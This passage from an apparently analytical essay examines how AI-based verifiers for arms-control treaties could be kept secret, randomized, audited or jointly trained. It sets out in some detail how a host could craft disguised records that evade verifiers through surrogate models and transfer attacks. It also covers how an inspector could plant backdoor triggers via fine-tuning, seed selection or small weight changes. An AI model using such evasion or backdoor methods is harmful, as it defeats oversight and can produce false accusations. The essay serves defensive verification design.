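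If the defender announces its choice first, the game becomes a Stackelberg game, in which one side leads and the other responds. The defender's best choice to announce is the defended model. The attacker then practises on a defended model too, and its payoff rises to 36.41 per cent, which leaves the defender 0.34 percentage points worse off than if it had not announced its choice.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the comparison for nine attacks on two image sets. Transparency hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the defender's loss from transparency was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

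These losses are small because the defender disclosed only whether its model had defences. The attacker still had no access to the weights, so the figures don't measure how much the defender would lose by publishing them.

The loss also depends on a restriction in the game. A defender that announces its choice has to name one model, so it can no longer randomise. If it could announce the odds and keep the result of the draw secret, it would lose nothing. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a game of directly opposed interests, a side that plays its best random strategy does just as well when its opponent knows the odds. An inspector could therefore publish how it will choose between verifiers without putting itself at a disadvantage, as long as the host can't find out which one it has chosen.

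Average payoffs are also a poor measure of what a treaty host wants, because a host that needs a 90.9 per cent chance of passing to risk cheating would not cheat whether its chance was 36.07 per cent or 36.41 per cent.

### One powerful host

The bank's thousands of applicants make different guesses about the classifier, so their mistakes partly average out, whereas a treaty host applies a single guess to all its records. When Ghalme and colleagues simulated applicants with a single feature, secrecy added about 35 points to the classifier's error in roughly half the runs and nothing in the rest, presumably because the applicants' guess was too low in some runs and high enough in others. An inspector with one host depends on a single guess and may not know whether it was too low.

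Applicants in the model do the least they think will work, but a powerful state with a lot at stake could raise every score by the full 0.2. The naive threshold would then let through the same 20 per cent of records whether or not the host knew the threshold, and the hardened threshold would cause no false alarms even if the inspector kept it secret. Secrecy can still help against such a host if it doesn't know what to change. A real record has many features, and the host would learn from the weights which changes affect the verdict and in which direction.

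Ghalme and colleagues tested a milder version of this, in which applicants went a little further than their estimate required. On the loan data, this closed the gap between secrecy and publication only when applicants had both seen about 1,000 examples and spent an extra 10 per cent of their budget.

A state could get that information in ways that a loan applicant can't, such as training surrogate models, recruiting someone from the inspector's team or stealing the weights. Even ordinary borrowers in Germany have pooled their data to try to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. A state's past verdicts are nearly all "compliant", so they would help it less than past decisions help the simulated borrowers, whose samples always included at least one refusal.

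As a host learns more about the verifier, the price of opacity moves towards zero. Whether this should worry the inspector depends on which threshold the verifier uses. If a host stole the naive threshold, the inspector would lose all the protection that secrecy gave it. If a host stole the hardened threshold, honest hosts would trigger fewer false alarms, and the inspector would miss no more violations than before.

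### False alarms and missed violations

The price of opacity gives false alarms and missed violations equal weight, but two states are unlikely to consider them equally bad. For any given verifier, secrecy can only turn passes into failures, because a host that knows the rule can make any change that would otherwise get a record through by luck. Ghalme and colleagues prove this for their model, so whenever the price of opacity is positive, the extra errors are false alarms.

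Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for applicants with beliefs about a hidden threshold. No disclosure policy produces fewer false alarms than publishing the threshold, but publishing nothing never lets through more violations than publishing it. An inspector that cared only about missed violations would therefore have no reason to publish a verifier it had already built, although an honest host, which worries about false alarms, would want to see it.

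But false alarms hurt the inspector too, especially if violations are rare. Suppose only 1 per cent of records are violations, and scores are still spread evenly below 0.5 for violating records and above it for compliant ones. With the hardened threshold hidden and the host guessing 0.65, the verifier would falsely flag 39.6 per cent of all records as violations. If the treaty sent the matter to people after the third accusation, they would be called in after seven or eight checks on average. An inspector with such a verifier would have to publish it, or at least tell the host how to prepare.

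The host's honesty also determines whether the two sides share any interests. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) attributes the benefits of transparency to the rule-maker's and applicants' interests not being completely opposed. In some of its algorithms, the rule-maker occasionally approves everybody, so that applicants have no reason to hide their true features. A treaty inspector could hardly copy this, because a cheating host that knew when the verifier would pass everything would submit its violations then.

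The case for publishing also assumes that the inspector can build a verifier that makes few errors once the host has it. The 0.7 threshold works only because the example limits the host to a change of 0.2. If the host could make a change of 0.3, violating records that started between 0.4 and 0.5 would pass, and the inspector would have to raise the threshold to 0.8. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for a model that reads treaty records. If a published verifier were wrong about a quarter of the time, like the best defended CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, secrecy would have to change the verdict in about half of all cases before the theorem guaranteed that it does harm. A verifier built with current methods is probably closer to the naive threshold than to the hardened one, which favours keeping it secret for as long as the secret lasts.

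## Holding back some verifier variants

An inspector that builds several verifiers instead of one can let the host examine many of them and still leave it unsure which will read its records. The nearest precedent comes from nuclear inspections, where both states want to be the last to examine the measuring machine in private, the host to certify it and the inspector to authenticate it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a procedure with six steps:

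1. The two states design the machine together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. The two states seal the rest as spares.
4. The inspector examines the take-home copy in its own laboratory.
5. The two states test the chosen copy together on site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

A host that alters some of the copies has to hope that the inspector uses an altered one and takes home a clean one. With ten copies and one taken home, the host's best plan is to alter five. This works 27.8 per cent of the time, and the host gets caught half the time. If the inspector takes three copies home, the best plan works only 13.3 per cent of the time. (These figures are calculated, not from a source, and assume that the laboratory always recognises an altered copy.)

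In their slides for the same meeting, MacArthur and colleagues say that examining one copy gives assurance about the other only "if the two remain identical", so both states have to guard the machines at every stage. They warn that this can be cumbersome and expensive. The selection also has to happen before the machines measure any secret items, because, as Tolk notes, an inspector can't take a machine away for testing after that.

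Two states could use this procedure unchanged for the computers in the sealed room. It adds little for the weights, since comparing hashes already shows whether two files are identical. It also doesn't protect against a host that studies the shared design. Under joint development, both states keep a reference copy, and a disguised record that passes one copy of a verifier passes every copy. Random selection makes it harder for the host to get such a record through only if the verifiers differ.

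### Drawing from a pool the host has audited

Suppose the inspector trains 20 variants of the verifier and gives the host the weights of all 20. The host audits them and runs its own records through them. The sealed room stores all 20, so the host can't tell from a delivery which variant the inspector will use. For each check, the inspector picks one or more variants at random and keeps the choice secret until the host can no longer change its records.

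If the host has disguised a violating record so that it misleads 18 of the 20, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing when the inspector draws one variant. Drawing more variants lowers that chance if a single objection is enough for a "not compliant" verdict. The table also shows what happens when the rule requires two objections, and how often a compliant record fails if each variant raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of such records, independently of the others. (All the figures are calculated from these assumptions.)

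| Variants drawn | Objections needed | Evasion, 18 of 20 misled | Evasion, 19 of 20 misled | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 71.6% | 85.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 98.4% | 100% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1 | 23.7% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 2 | 76.3% | 100% | 0.4% |

A majority vote among three variants is worse for the inspector than using one, because the inspector catches the violation only if both of the variants that recognise it are drawn. If one objection is enough, the group catches every record that any of its members would have caught alone.

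A host that needs a 90.9 per cent chance of passing would stay honest if its disguise misled only 18 of the 20 variants. If the disguise misled 19, the host would cheat when the inspector draws one variant, but not when the inspector draws two or more and a single objection is enough to fail it. The inspector can therefore deter such a host unless its disguise misleads all 20.

Drawing a new variant for each record also helps. Suppose the inspector checks five violating records, and the same disguise misleads the same 18 variants each time. The host passes all five checks 59 per cent of the time if the inspector draws a new variant for each record, but 90 per cent of the time if the inspector draws one variant and uses it for all five.

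The host should insist that the draw is random, because an inspector that had planted a false-accusation trigger in one variant could otherwise choose that variant every time. A lottery that both states control would select it in one check out of 20. But if the inspector draws ten variants for each check, the planted one would take part in half of the checks.

None of this matters if the host can get a record past every variant in the pool. The host has all 20 sets of weights, so it can keep revising a record until no variant flags it, and every figure in the evasion columns then becomes 100 per cent.

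### Whether one disguise can mislead them all

Researchers have tested the equivalent defence on images, usually by choosing one classifier at random for each picture, and early results looked excellent. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) re-examined a pair of classifiers that seemed to keep 61.1 per cent accuracy under attack, against 45.7 per cent for a single adversarially trained model. The earlier test had in effect attacked an average of the two classifiers, which resembled neither. When they used an attack designed for random choice, the pair's accuracy fell to 40.7 per cent, below that of the single model.

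They also tested three classifiers that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each kept about 87 per cent accuracy on images altered to mislead one of the others. Random choice among the three gave 43.36 per cent accuracy under the standard attack and 14.88 per cent under the adapted attack. For the average to be that low, at least 55 per cent of the altered images must have misled all three classifiers (calculated here from the published average). A disguise built for one variant may therefore fail on the others, even though a host that has every variant could find one that works on all of them.

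In a later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when random choice can help. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can mislead each of two models. Let P be the share on which the attacker can mislead either model but can't find a single alteration that misleads both. Random choice beats the better model alone only if

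P > |η₁ − η₂|.

In that case the best policy is to use each model half the time, and the attacker succeeds on a share (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2 of inputs. If an attacker can mislead each model on 40 per cent of inputs and P is 10 per cent, random choice lowers the attacker's success rate to 35 per cent. The condition also means that choosing randomly between a strong variant and a weak one can be worse than using the strong one alone.

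For a larger pool, Dbouk and Shanbhag order the models from least to most vulnerable and prove that the attacker's success rate can't fall below the smallest value of η_k/k, where η_k is the rate against the k-th model. With 20 equally vulnerable variants, random choice could at best divide the rate by 20, and only if no alteration ever misleads two variants. They say it is very hard to make much progress toward that condition because of transfer, where an alteration that misleads one model also misleads others.

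Their own training method, which builds each new model to resist attacks on the group so far, produced modest gains. Choosing at random among five small classifiers cut the attacker's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 58.01 to 52.65 per cent, whereas the theoretical minimum for five equally vulnerable models is 11.6 per cent. With two larger designs, the rate fell by between three and four points. Running every model and averaging their scores gave about the same protection as random choice but took several times as much computation.

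An inspector may do better to put the same effort into one verifier. Sitawarin and colleagues trained four image classifiers, each to resist attacks developed on a different public model. The best possible random choice among the four was 73.0 per cent accurate. A single classifier trained against all four attacks was 90.4 to 96.3 per cent accurate, depending on the attack. The attackers in this test didn't have the classifiers' weights, so the result applies to an inspector that keeps its verifiers secret.

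Secretly mixing defended and undefended models gained the defender little in the games that Fenaux and colleagues analysed. They suggest that mixing unrelated defences might gain much more, but they didn't test this.

The image tests allow only tiny changes and measure a defense that picks a model at random. Flagging a record whenever any variant flags it would catch at least as many violations as a random draw from the same group. Even so, an attacker that can fool three models designed to differ with a single alteration more than half the time could probably fool a pool of similar verifiers on enough records to make cheating worthwhile.

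### What makes variants fail differently

Training a verifier several times easily produces models that are equally accurate overall but disagree on some records. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study such collections and give a limit on how much they can help. On records disguised to mislead one model, a second model's error rate can differ from the first's by at most the share of those records on which the two disagree. If a disguise misleads the first model on 90 per cent of records and the second disagrees with it on 10 per cent, the second is still wrong on at least 80 per cent.

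The disagreement that matters is therefore on disguised records, and the inspector can't fully measure it before knowing the disguise. In tests on small decision trees, Hsu and colleagues found that disagreement on ordinary data was a useful guide, because trees that differed more from the attacked tree resisted the attack better. But a difference in strictness alone doesn't help. Variants that look for the same features will all respond to the same disguise, and a strong enough version of it will pass the strictest variant.

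Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target several published models at once. They expect this to be difficult because it takes a lot of computation and because a suitable alteration might not exist. The computation required would hardly stop a state that runs large data centres, so an inspector would have to rely on the second reason. They report that switching models still helped against such attacks in their tests on decision trees.

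Language models seem to share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models' answers on questions that both had got wrong. It found that two related versions of Meta's Llama gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, did so 99.87 per cent of the time. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, so improving every variant might also make them more alike.

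*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern among 15 models. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

All 15 were wrong on 1.6 per cent of questions, even though nobody had written them to mislead. A rule that lets any variant object could help on the other 98.4 per cent, where at least one was right. If each had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have been wrong together on only 0.003 per cent of questions.

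Two variants that can answer only "compliant" or "not compliant" always agree when both are wrong, so the two states would need to measure how often the variants are wrong about the same records. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure. It takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. If two variants each miss 10 per cent of violations independently, the share is about 5 per cent. A much higher share on test violations would show that the second variant adds little.

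Changing only the random numbers at the start of training may not make variants different enough. Sitawarin and colleagues considered differences in design, early training and data preparation when choosing public models to defend against. They found that the training procedure mattered most, such as whether the builder had used adversarial training and which kind. Treaty variants could also start from different developers' base models, although the overlap between unrelated language models suggests that this would not guarantee enough difference.

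Giving the variants different evidence is more promising. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) build each classifier on a different subset of an input's features and use a random few of them to answer each query. They report that attackers needed more queries to get past this system than past an ordinary classifier. They tested it on synthetic data against an attacker who saw only the answers, so the experiment doesn't show what a host with the weights could do.

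Under a treaty, one variant could read the training data, another the program that used it, and a third the logs of chips and energy. To hide a violation, the host would then have to disguise all three kinds of evidence consistently. But each variant would have less evidence, and might miss a violation that is visible only by comparing the data with the program.

Differences between variants also make it easier to recover their training data. Hsu and colleagues trained decision trees on 100 data points and tried to reconstruct the data from the published trees. They recovered more from larger sets of trees, and more still when the trees differed widely. An inspector might train its verifiers on secret examples of violations, perhaps from its own weapons research or its spies. The host could learn more about those examples from twenty dissimilar variants than from one verifier.

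### Auditing fifteen and using five

The inspector can let the host audit a random part of the pool and use the rest unseen. Cryptographers call this cut-and-choose and use it to check a party that might cheat. The inspector trains 20 variants and commits to them by publishing a hash of each. The host picks 15 of the hashes at random and receives the matching files to audit. If the host finds a hidden trigger in any of them, it can reject the whole pool. If it finds none, only the other five are used to judge records. They go into the sealed room, where a device checks them against their hashes.

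An inspector that plants a trigger in one variant has a 75 per cent chance of having to hand that variant over, and the host catches the inspector only if the audit detects the trigger. At a detection rate of 22.2 per cent, the average for auditing tools on AuditBench's hardest models, the host catches the inspector 16.7 per cent of the time. Better auditing raises that figure, but the planted variant reaches the sealed room in 25 per cent of cases however good the audit is.

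These odds may still deter the inspector. With a 25 per cent chance of success and a 16.7 per cent chance of exposure, planting a trigger pays only if exposure would cost less than about 1.5 times what success would gain. Planting triggers in two variants raises the chance that at least one escapes the audit set to 44.7 per cent, but it also raises the chance of exposure to about 31 per cent. (These calculations assume that the audit examines each variant independently and that nobody discovers a planted trigger after it has worked.)

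The drawback for the host is that it never sees the models used to judge it. Nuclear specialists would object. MacArthur and colleagues rule out "black boxes", meaning any part of the system that one side doesn't fully understand, and they add "no secret keys" in their slides. Unseen variants break that rule, although drawing from a fully audited pool would respect it.

The main danger to the host is a false accusation, since the number of verdicts limits leaks whatever the weights contain. The host also loses its best protection against this, because it can't privately run its own records through the five variants that matter. A joint test in the sealed room could partly make up for the loss. The two states could also agree that a verdict from an unseen variant can send a record to a second check but can't be grounds for an accusation.

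The inspector's difficulty is that the 15 audited variants make good surrogates for the other five. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, developed altered images on groups of 1 to 64 classifiers and tried them on classifiers outside the group. The attack's success rate followed the formula

success rate = α log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates and α and C depend on the target and the attack. Each doubling of the group therefore added about the same amount. The pattern also held for six defended targets, two of them adversarially trained. Using a different set of surrogates, Liu and colleagues misled GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, more than 90 per cent of the time.

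By that formula, an attacker with 15 surrogates gets about 65 per cent of the improvement gained by going from 1 to 64. The result could be worse for a treaty, because Liu and colleagues chose targets that differed in design from the surrogates. The same builder would make all 20 treaty variants, probably with similar training, so a disguise that misled the audited 15 would be more likely to mislead the other five.

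The host would still be less certain than if it had the models themselves. It could develop a disguise on ten of the audited variants and try it on the remaining five, which are a random sample from the same pool. But misleading all five would establish, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the disguise works on at least 55 per cent of such variants. To establish a rate of 90.9 per cent, the host would need a perfect result on 32. (This is a standard statistical calculation, applied here to a very large pool. The exact figures for a pool of 20 would differ somewhat.)

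If the audit also revealed how the inspector trained its variants, the host could train as many more as it liked. The inspector therefore has reason to hand over the weights without the full training method, although this would make the weights harder for the host to audit.

A larger pool protects the host better but the inspector less. If the inspector committed to 100 variants and the host audited 95, a single planted variant would fall in the audited set 95 per cent of the time, but the host would have 95 surrogates to practise on. By Liu and colleagues' formula, going from 15 to 95 surrogates strengthens the attack about two thirds as much as going from 1 to 15. The host would also have to audit 95 models, and a hurried audit is less likely to recognise a trigger.

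All of this protection depends on keeping five files secret in a building that the host controls.

### False alarms and disagreements

Using several variants together multiplies the computation. *CEAR* (2026), a paper on defending groups of image classifiers, notes that the extra time and memory are often acceptable where safety matters. They should be acceptable in a treaty too, because running a model takes few resources compared with negotiating an inspection. Twenty variants with 14 billion weights each would take up 560 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary disk.

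False alarms are a more serious drawback. If ten variants each independently flag 1 per cent of compliant records, and one flag is enough to raise an alarm, together they raise alarms on 9.6 per cent of those records. In a month with 300 checks, an honest host would face about 29 false alarms, compared with three from a single variant. If the variants all made the same mistakes, the rate would stay at 1 per cent, but they would probably miss the same violations too.

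The inspector could raise the threshold at which each variant flags a record. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, each of ten independent variants could flag only about one compliant record in a thousand, and each would then miss more violations. Requiring at least two variants to flag a record would cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but let through 76.3 per cent of the violating records that mislead 18 variants.

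A split result would also be hard to defend. Suppose 1 per cent of the records are violations, disguised to get past 18 of the 20 variants, and the inspector draws ten variants. A record flagged by exactly one of the ten has only a 5.5 per cent chance of being a real violation, and a record flagged by exactly two has about a 37 per cent chance. Both figures follow from Bayes' rule and the assumptions behind the table. The host could fairly point out that the other variants had passed the record.

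A cheating host could use the same excuse. If it can explain away four accusations in five, it needs only a 66.7 per cent chance of passing for cheating to be worthwhile. If it had misled 18 variants, the only rule in the table that would deter it is to draw ten variants and require one objection.

Reporting the votes might settle some disputes, but it would also leak more information. The number of objections among ten variants can reveal up to 3.5 bits per check, and a list of which variants objected can reveal up to ten bits. To limit this, the sealed room would have to combine the votes and release a single verdict.

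The states could instead have human arbiters review records on which the variants disagree, before anyone makes an accusation. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues describe an earlier system by Smutz and Stavrou that labels an input "uncertain" when its classifiers disagree too much. With ten independent variants, an honest host would have to show the arbiters almost one in ten of its sampled records, including some that it had agreed to let only a machine read.

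## Publishing the base model and keeping the last fine-tuning secret

Instead of hiding whole models, the inspector could hide only the last stage of training:

1. The two states choose a base model with public weights, and both audit it.
2. The inspector fine-tunes the base in its own laboratory on examples of compliant and violating records.
3. The inspector commits to the finished file by publishing its hash.
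4. The sealed room checks the file against the hash and uses that version for inspections.

The host hopes that a small change to a model it has audited can't hide much. The inspector keeps its training examples secret and hopes that the host can't rehearse against a finished verifier it has never seen.

These hopes conflict because a smaller change to the base lets the host learn more about the verifier from its audit, but also makes the base a better surrogate for the verifier. Experiments suggest that the base is often a very good surrogate, so the inspector gains less from keeping the fine-tuning secret than it might expect. The host probably gains even less from its audit, because the inspector can plant a trigger with a small change.

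### What a fine-tuned model inherits

The early layers of a neural network turn its input into a list of numbers that represents which learned features are present, and the last layers turn that list into an answer. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only a little. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a survey, notes that the part of the network that extracts features stays close to the original even if the builder retrains every layer. A disguise that makes a violating record look innocent to the base model will therefore often have a similar effect on the verifier. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) calls this defect inheritance.

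Fine-tuning moves the boundary between one answer and another, which can undo a weak attack. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) shows altered pictures that had only just crossed a boundary in the base model and were back on the correct side after fine-tuning. Pictures that the attack had pushed further stayed on the wrong side. The attack used one alteration for all pictures, made without knowing the final model's task. In one test, it succeeded on between 30 and 72 per cent of pictures, depending on how the builder had trained the base model.

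In *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), Zhang, Song and colleagues measured how much a shared origin helps an attacker. They altered images of digits to fool one network and tested them on a second, counting only images that the second had read correctly before the change. The second network still read more than 80 per cent of the altered images correctly when the two had been trained independently, 70.6 per cent when both came from a common ancestor, and 17.5 per cent when the second had been fine-tuned from the first.

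In that last case, the attack developed on the base model did more damage than the same simple attack developed on the fine-tuned network. A more thorough search using the final weights would presumably find an attack at least as damaging, so the result mainly shows how well a base model can substitute for the network fine-tuned from it. These figures come from the most striking of several tasks, and the fine-tuning used only 74 images, which may have left the fine-tuned network unusually similar to the base.

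Later studies found the same weakness in larger models. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, fine-tuned public image models for ten sets of pictures. An attack that used only the base model made the fine-tuned models misclassify 93.1 per cent of pictures on average. That figure counts any wrong category and includes pictures the models would have misclassified without the attack. In a separate comparison, larger models did somewhat better, with an error rate of 75.3 per cent compared with 93.1 per cent for small ones.

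Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, attacked more than 20 models that other researchers had built on CLIP, a public model that relates pictures to text. One model, which labels the parts of a picture, scored 54.1 on its usual measure with ordinary pictures but only 6.1 with altered ones. Models that answer written questions about pictures kept 67 per cent of their normal performance. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models rely partly on patterns in the language of the question, which the attack did not change. A treaty verifier would not have this protection, because the host writes nearly everything the verifier reads.

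### Text classifiers

The closest test for a verifier that reads text comes from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*. They searched for short phrases that disrupted the predictions of a public language model, RoBERTa-large, then tried the phrases on classifiers fine-tuned from that model for six tasks, such as spotting fake reviews. Inserting the phrases into the texts changed 49.9 per cent of the classifiers' correct answers on average, compared with about 18 per cent for random words of the same length.

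The shared base explains only part of this. The same phrases changed about 41 per cent of correct answers in classifiers built on a different language model, BERT-large. (The 18 and 41 per cent figures are averages calculated from the published results.) For text, an inspector might therefore gain little by hiding which base model it used.

The classifiers in this test answered by predicting a missing word, as the base model had learned to do. Xu and colleagues report that classifiers with a new output layer instead were not vulnerable to the phrases. A verifier that answers by writing the word "compliant" is more like the vulnerable kind, so replacing its output layer looks like an easy precaution. But the attackers searched for their phrases without using any knowledge of the task, whereas a treaty host knows what the verifier is for and could use that knowledge. The models were also small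 by current standards, and most had seen only 16 training examples per category.

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent language models and found that inputs developed to bypass a public model's safety training worked best on that model's own fine-tuned versions. The study measured whether a model produced harmful text, so its success rates don't translate into evasion probabilities, but the fine-tuned models again inherited the public model's weaknesses.

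### How much fine-tuning helps

An inspector can weaken the inheritance by changing more of the model. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, tested this in August 2026 with models that read EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The attacker had a public base model and 20 labelled examples per category, but could not see or query the final models. Some of these had only a new output layer, and in others the researchers had fine-tuned the whole network. The table shows how much accuracy the attack cost them, in percentage points. (The second row is calculated from the published results.)

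| Task | New output layer only | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three tasks | 31.8 | 14.0 |
| Seizure detection (two possible answers) | 28.1 | 8.6 |

Seizure detection is the closest match to a verdict because it also has two answers. A loss of 8.6 points is far less than a treaty host needs if it must have a 90.9 per cent chance of passing. But this was a one-step attack with small changes, and the attacker did better with more examples. On another of the three tasks, the average loss rose from 20.1 points with 20 examples per category to 30.3 with 100. Examples from a different laboratory's recordings also worked, though less well. A host has its own records and the text of the treaty, so it could produce far more than 100 examples.

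Zheng and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. Under attack, the error rate was 95.2 per cent with LoRA and 93.1 per cent with full fine-tuning.

The choice of base model made a much bigger difference. When the base had gone through adversarial training, the error rate fell below 45 per cent with LoRA and below 30 per cent with full fine-tuning. If the two states publish a base, they should probably publish one already trained to resist attacks.

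The inspector can also use its knowledge of the host's surrogate, as in the PubDef experiments. In one test, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned models on pictures altered with their own attack on the base, and the models then kept between 88 and 95 per cent accuracy against that attack. When they trained the models against a different published attack, accuracy fell to about 25 per cent for two of the three. The inspector would therefore have to anticipate the host's method as well as its surrogate. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* proposes keeping only the weights that matter for the new task, which reduces the number of inherited defects. A host could try the same trimming on its own copy of the base.

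A host can also make better surrogates by fine-tuning the base model several times on its own examples, and then practise on the results. A disguise that misleads all of these surrogates might still fail on the real verifier, because the inspector's examples may differ from the host's. But the surrogates would be closely related to the verifier, and the host would have to guess at much more if the inspector had trained the whole model secretly from scratch.

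### What an audit of the base leaves out

Fine-tuning is also a normal way to plant a backdoor. Khilar's backdoored models, and the hundreds of copies that Shenoy and colleagues trained to have hidden behaviours, all began as ordinary base models. An audit of those bases would have found none of these behaviours, because fine-tuning added them later. The host could not run Khilar's scan here, because it compares the base with the fine-tuned version and the host has only the base.

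The host also can't do a useful dry run. It can put its records through the base model, but the base hasn't yet been trained on what the inspector counts as a violation, so the results are little help in predicting false alarms. A trigger that the host's ordinary records set off could stay hidden until the first accusation, so auditing the base gives the host very little protection against the inspector.

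Publishing the base model is worth more as protection against whoever built it, including a host that slipped documents into public training data. The inspector can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a trigger planted in the base. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes a trigger in the fourteenth of an image model's 16 layers that stopped working completely if fine-tuning changed any earlier layer. But Xu and colleagues planted triggers in a language model that survived fine-tuning of the whole network. The triggers worked 99.5 per cent of the time in the resulting classifiers, which were about as accurate on ordinary texts as clean classifiers.

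### Limiting the secret change

The two states could agree on a maximum size for the change. A device in the sealed room would subtract the base's weights from the verifier's and confirm that the difference is below the limit, without showing the difference to either state. But a harmful change can be small, so this limit wouldn't reassure the host. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) examines whether flipping a single bit in one stored weight can make an image classifier mistake one chosen category for another, and reports that some pairs of categories are more vulnerable than others.

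Simple algebra also shows why size is a poor guide. Much of a network consists of tables of weights, W, that turn a list of numbers x into a new list Wx. Suppose the inspector adds to W a change of the simplest kind, uvᵀ, where u and v are fixed lists of numbers. The result becomes

Wx + (v·x)u,

where v·x measures how closely the input matches the pattern v. If ordinary records hardly match it, the change does almost nothing to them, but a record that matches it strongly gets a push in the direction u. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, such a change takes only 8,192 numbers to specify, in a model that may have billions of weights. (This illustrates the principle. It doesn't show how easily someone could build a working trigger this way.)

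A tight limit would also make the base a better surrogate.

The inspector could instead release the weights after the verifier's last inspection, so that the host can check them for a trigger. The risk of being caught might deter the inspector from planting one, but the host would have no protection during the inspections.

Under a stricter limit, the two states agree on the base model, the training examples and the program, and only the random seed stays secret. A seed is a number from which a computer generates all the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new layer. The host can then inspect all the examples, and the inspector has no opportunity to add a trigger of its own to them.

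This limit removes much of the inspector's secrecy. The host can run the agreed program with its own seeds and produce as many siblings of the verifier as it likes. If the real seed is random, these siblings are a fair sample of what the verifier might be. As with the audited variants, a disguise that passes 32 siblings out of 32 would be enough for a host that needs a 90.9 per cent chance of passing the real verifier. If the disguise passes 299 out of 299, the host could be 95 per cent confident that this chance is at least 99 per cent. Fine-tuning is cheap enough that a state could easily train 299 siblings.

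The siblings also give the host back its dry run, since it can put its innocent records through them and see how often they raise false alarms. Both uses of the siblings depend on how much the verdict varies from seed to seed. The secret seed protects the inspector only if a disguise that works with most seeds fails with a good many others. But a verifier that varies that much might also pass an honest host's record with one seed and flag it with another. Two states considering this design would first need to measure how much the verdict varies on disguised records and on honest ones.

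### Why the choice of seed matters

If the inspector picks the seed alone, it can try many and keep the one it likes best. Suppose, for illustration, that one seed in 1,000 produces a verifier that flags some harmless feature of the host's records. An inspector that tries 3,000 seeds has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and it will still have followed the agreed procedure. Publishing a hash doesn't prevent this selection, because the inspector publishes it after the search.

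A cleverer inspector might design the random numbers instead of searching for them, and in some simple models this alone can plant an undetectable backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies for a customer who hires someone untrustworthy to train a model. The customer can supply the random numbers used in training, the trainer can prove that it drew them honestly, or several parties can generate them together. Under a treaty, a host that supplied the numbers could rebuild the verifier exactly. Having the trainer prove that it drew them honestly would keep them secret, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving the whole training run correct takes considerably more work than the training itself. Generating the numbers together avoids giving either state control over them.

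They warn that all three remedies work when the trainer contributes only computing power, and that the problem is considerably harder when it also contributes expertise. If the inspector proposes the training examples and the program, the host needs its own experts to check that neither favours a false accusation, because a random seed wouldn't remove that bias.

### A joint seed

In a joint procedure, each state contributes a random number and a sealed machine combines them. It could work like this:

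1. The two states publish hashes of the base model, the training examples, the training program and a set of test records.
2. Each state privately picks a random number of 256 bits and publishes its hash.
3. Once both hashes are public, each state enters its number into the sealed machine, which checks it against the hash.
4. The machine combines the two numbers into the seed and runs the agreed training.
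5. The machine tries the finished model on the test records, reports only whether its error rates are acceptable, and publishes a hash of the weights.
6. The machine uses that model for the inspections. Neither state sees the weights beforehand.

The combination works even if only one state is honest. For example, each state could pick a digit from 0 to 9, and the machine could add the two and keep the last digit of the sum. If the inspector picks 7 and the host picks 5, the result is 2. If the host picks at random, all ten results are equally likely, whatever the inspector picks. The same holds with the roles reversed, and for 256-bit numbers combined bit by bit. The hashes in the second step stop either state from choosing its number after learning the other's to get the result it wants.

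Each state knows only its own number, so neither can work out the seed. The inspector can't pick a seed that suits it, and the host can't rebuild the verifier, though it can still fine-tune similar models from the same base with other seeds.

The states also have to agree in advance what happens if the finished model fails its test. If either state could demand a new draw for any reason, it could keep rejecting models until it got one it preferred. The report in the fifth step should therefore be the only ground for a new draw.

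When the verifier retires, the two states can reveal their numbers, and each can repeat the training at home. If the hash of the result matches the published one, the machine did what it should have. The check works only if training gives exactly the same weights every time, because a single rounding difference would change the hash. The check also comes too late to prevent a false accusation.

### What the joint seed assumes about the machine

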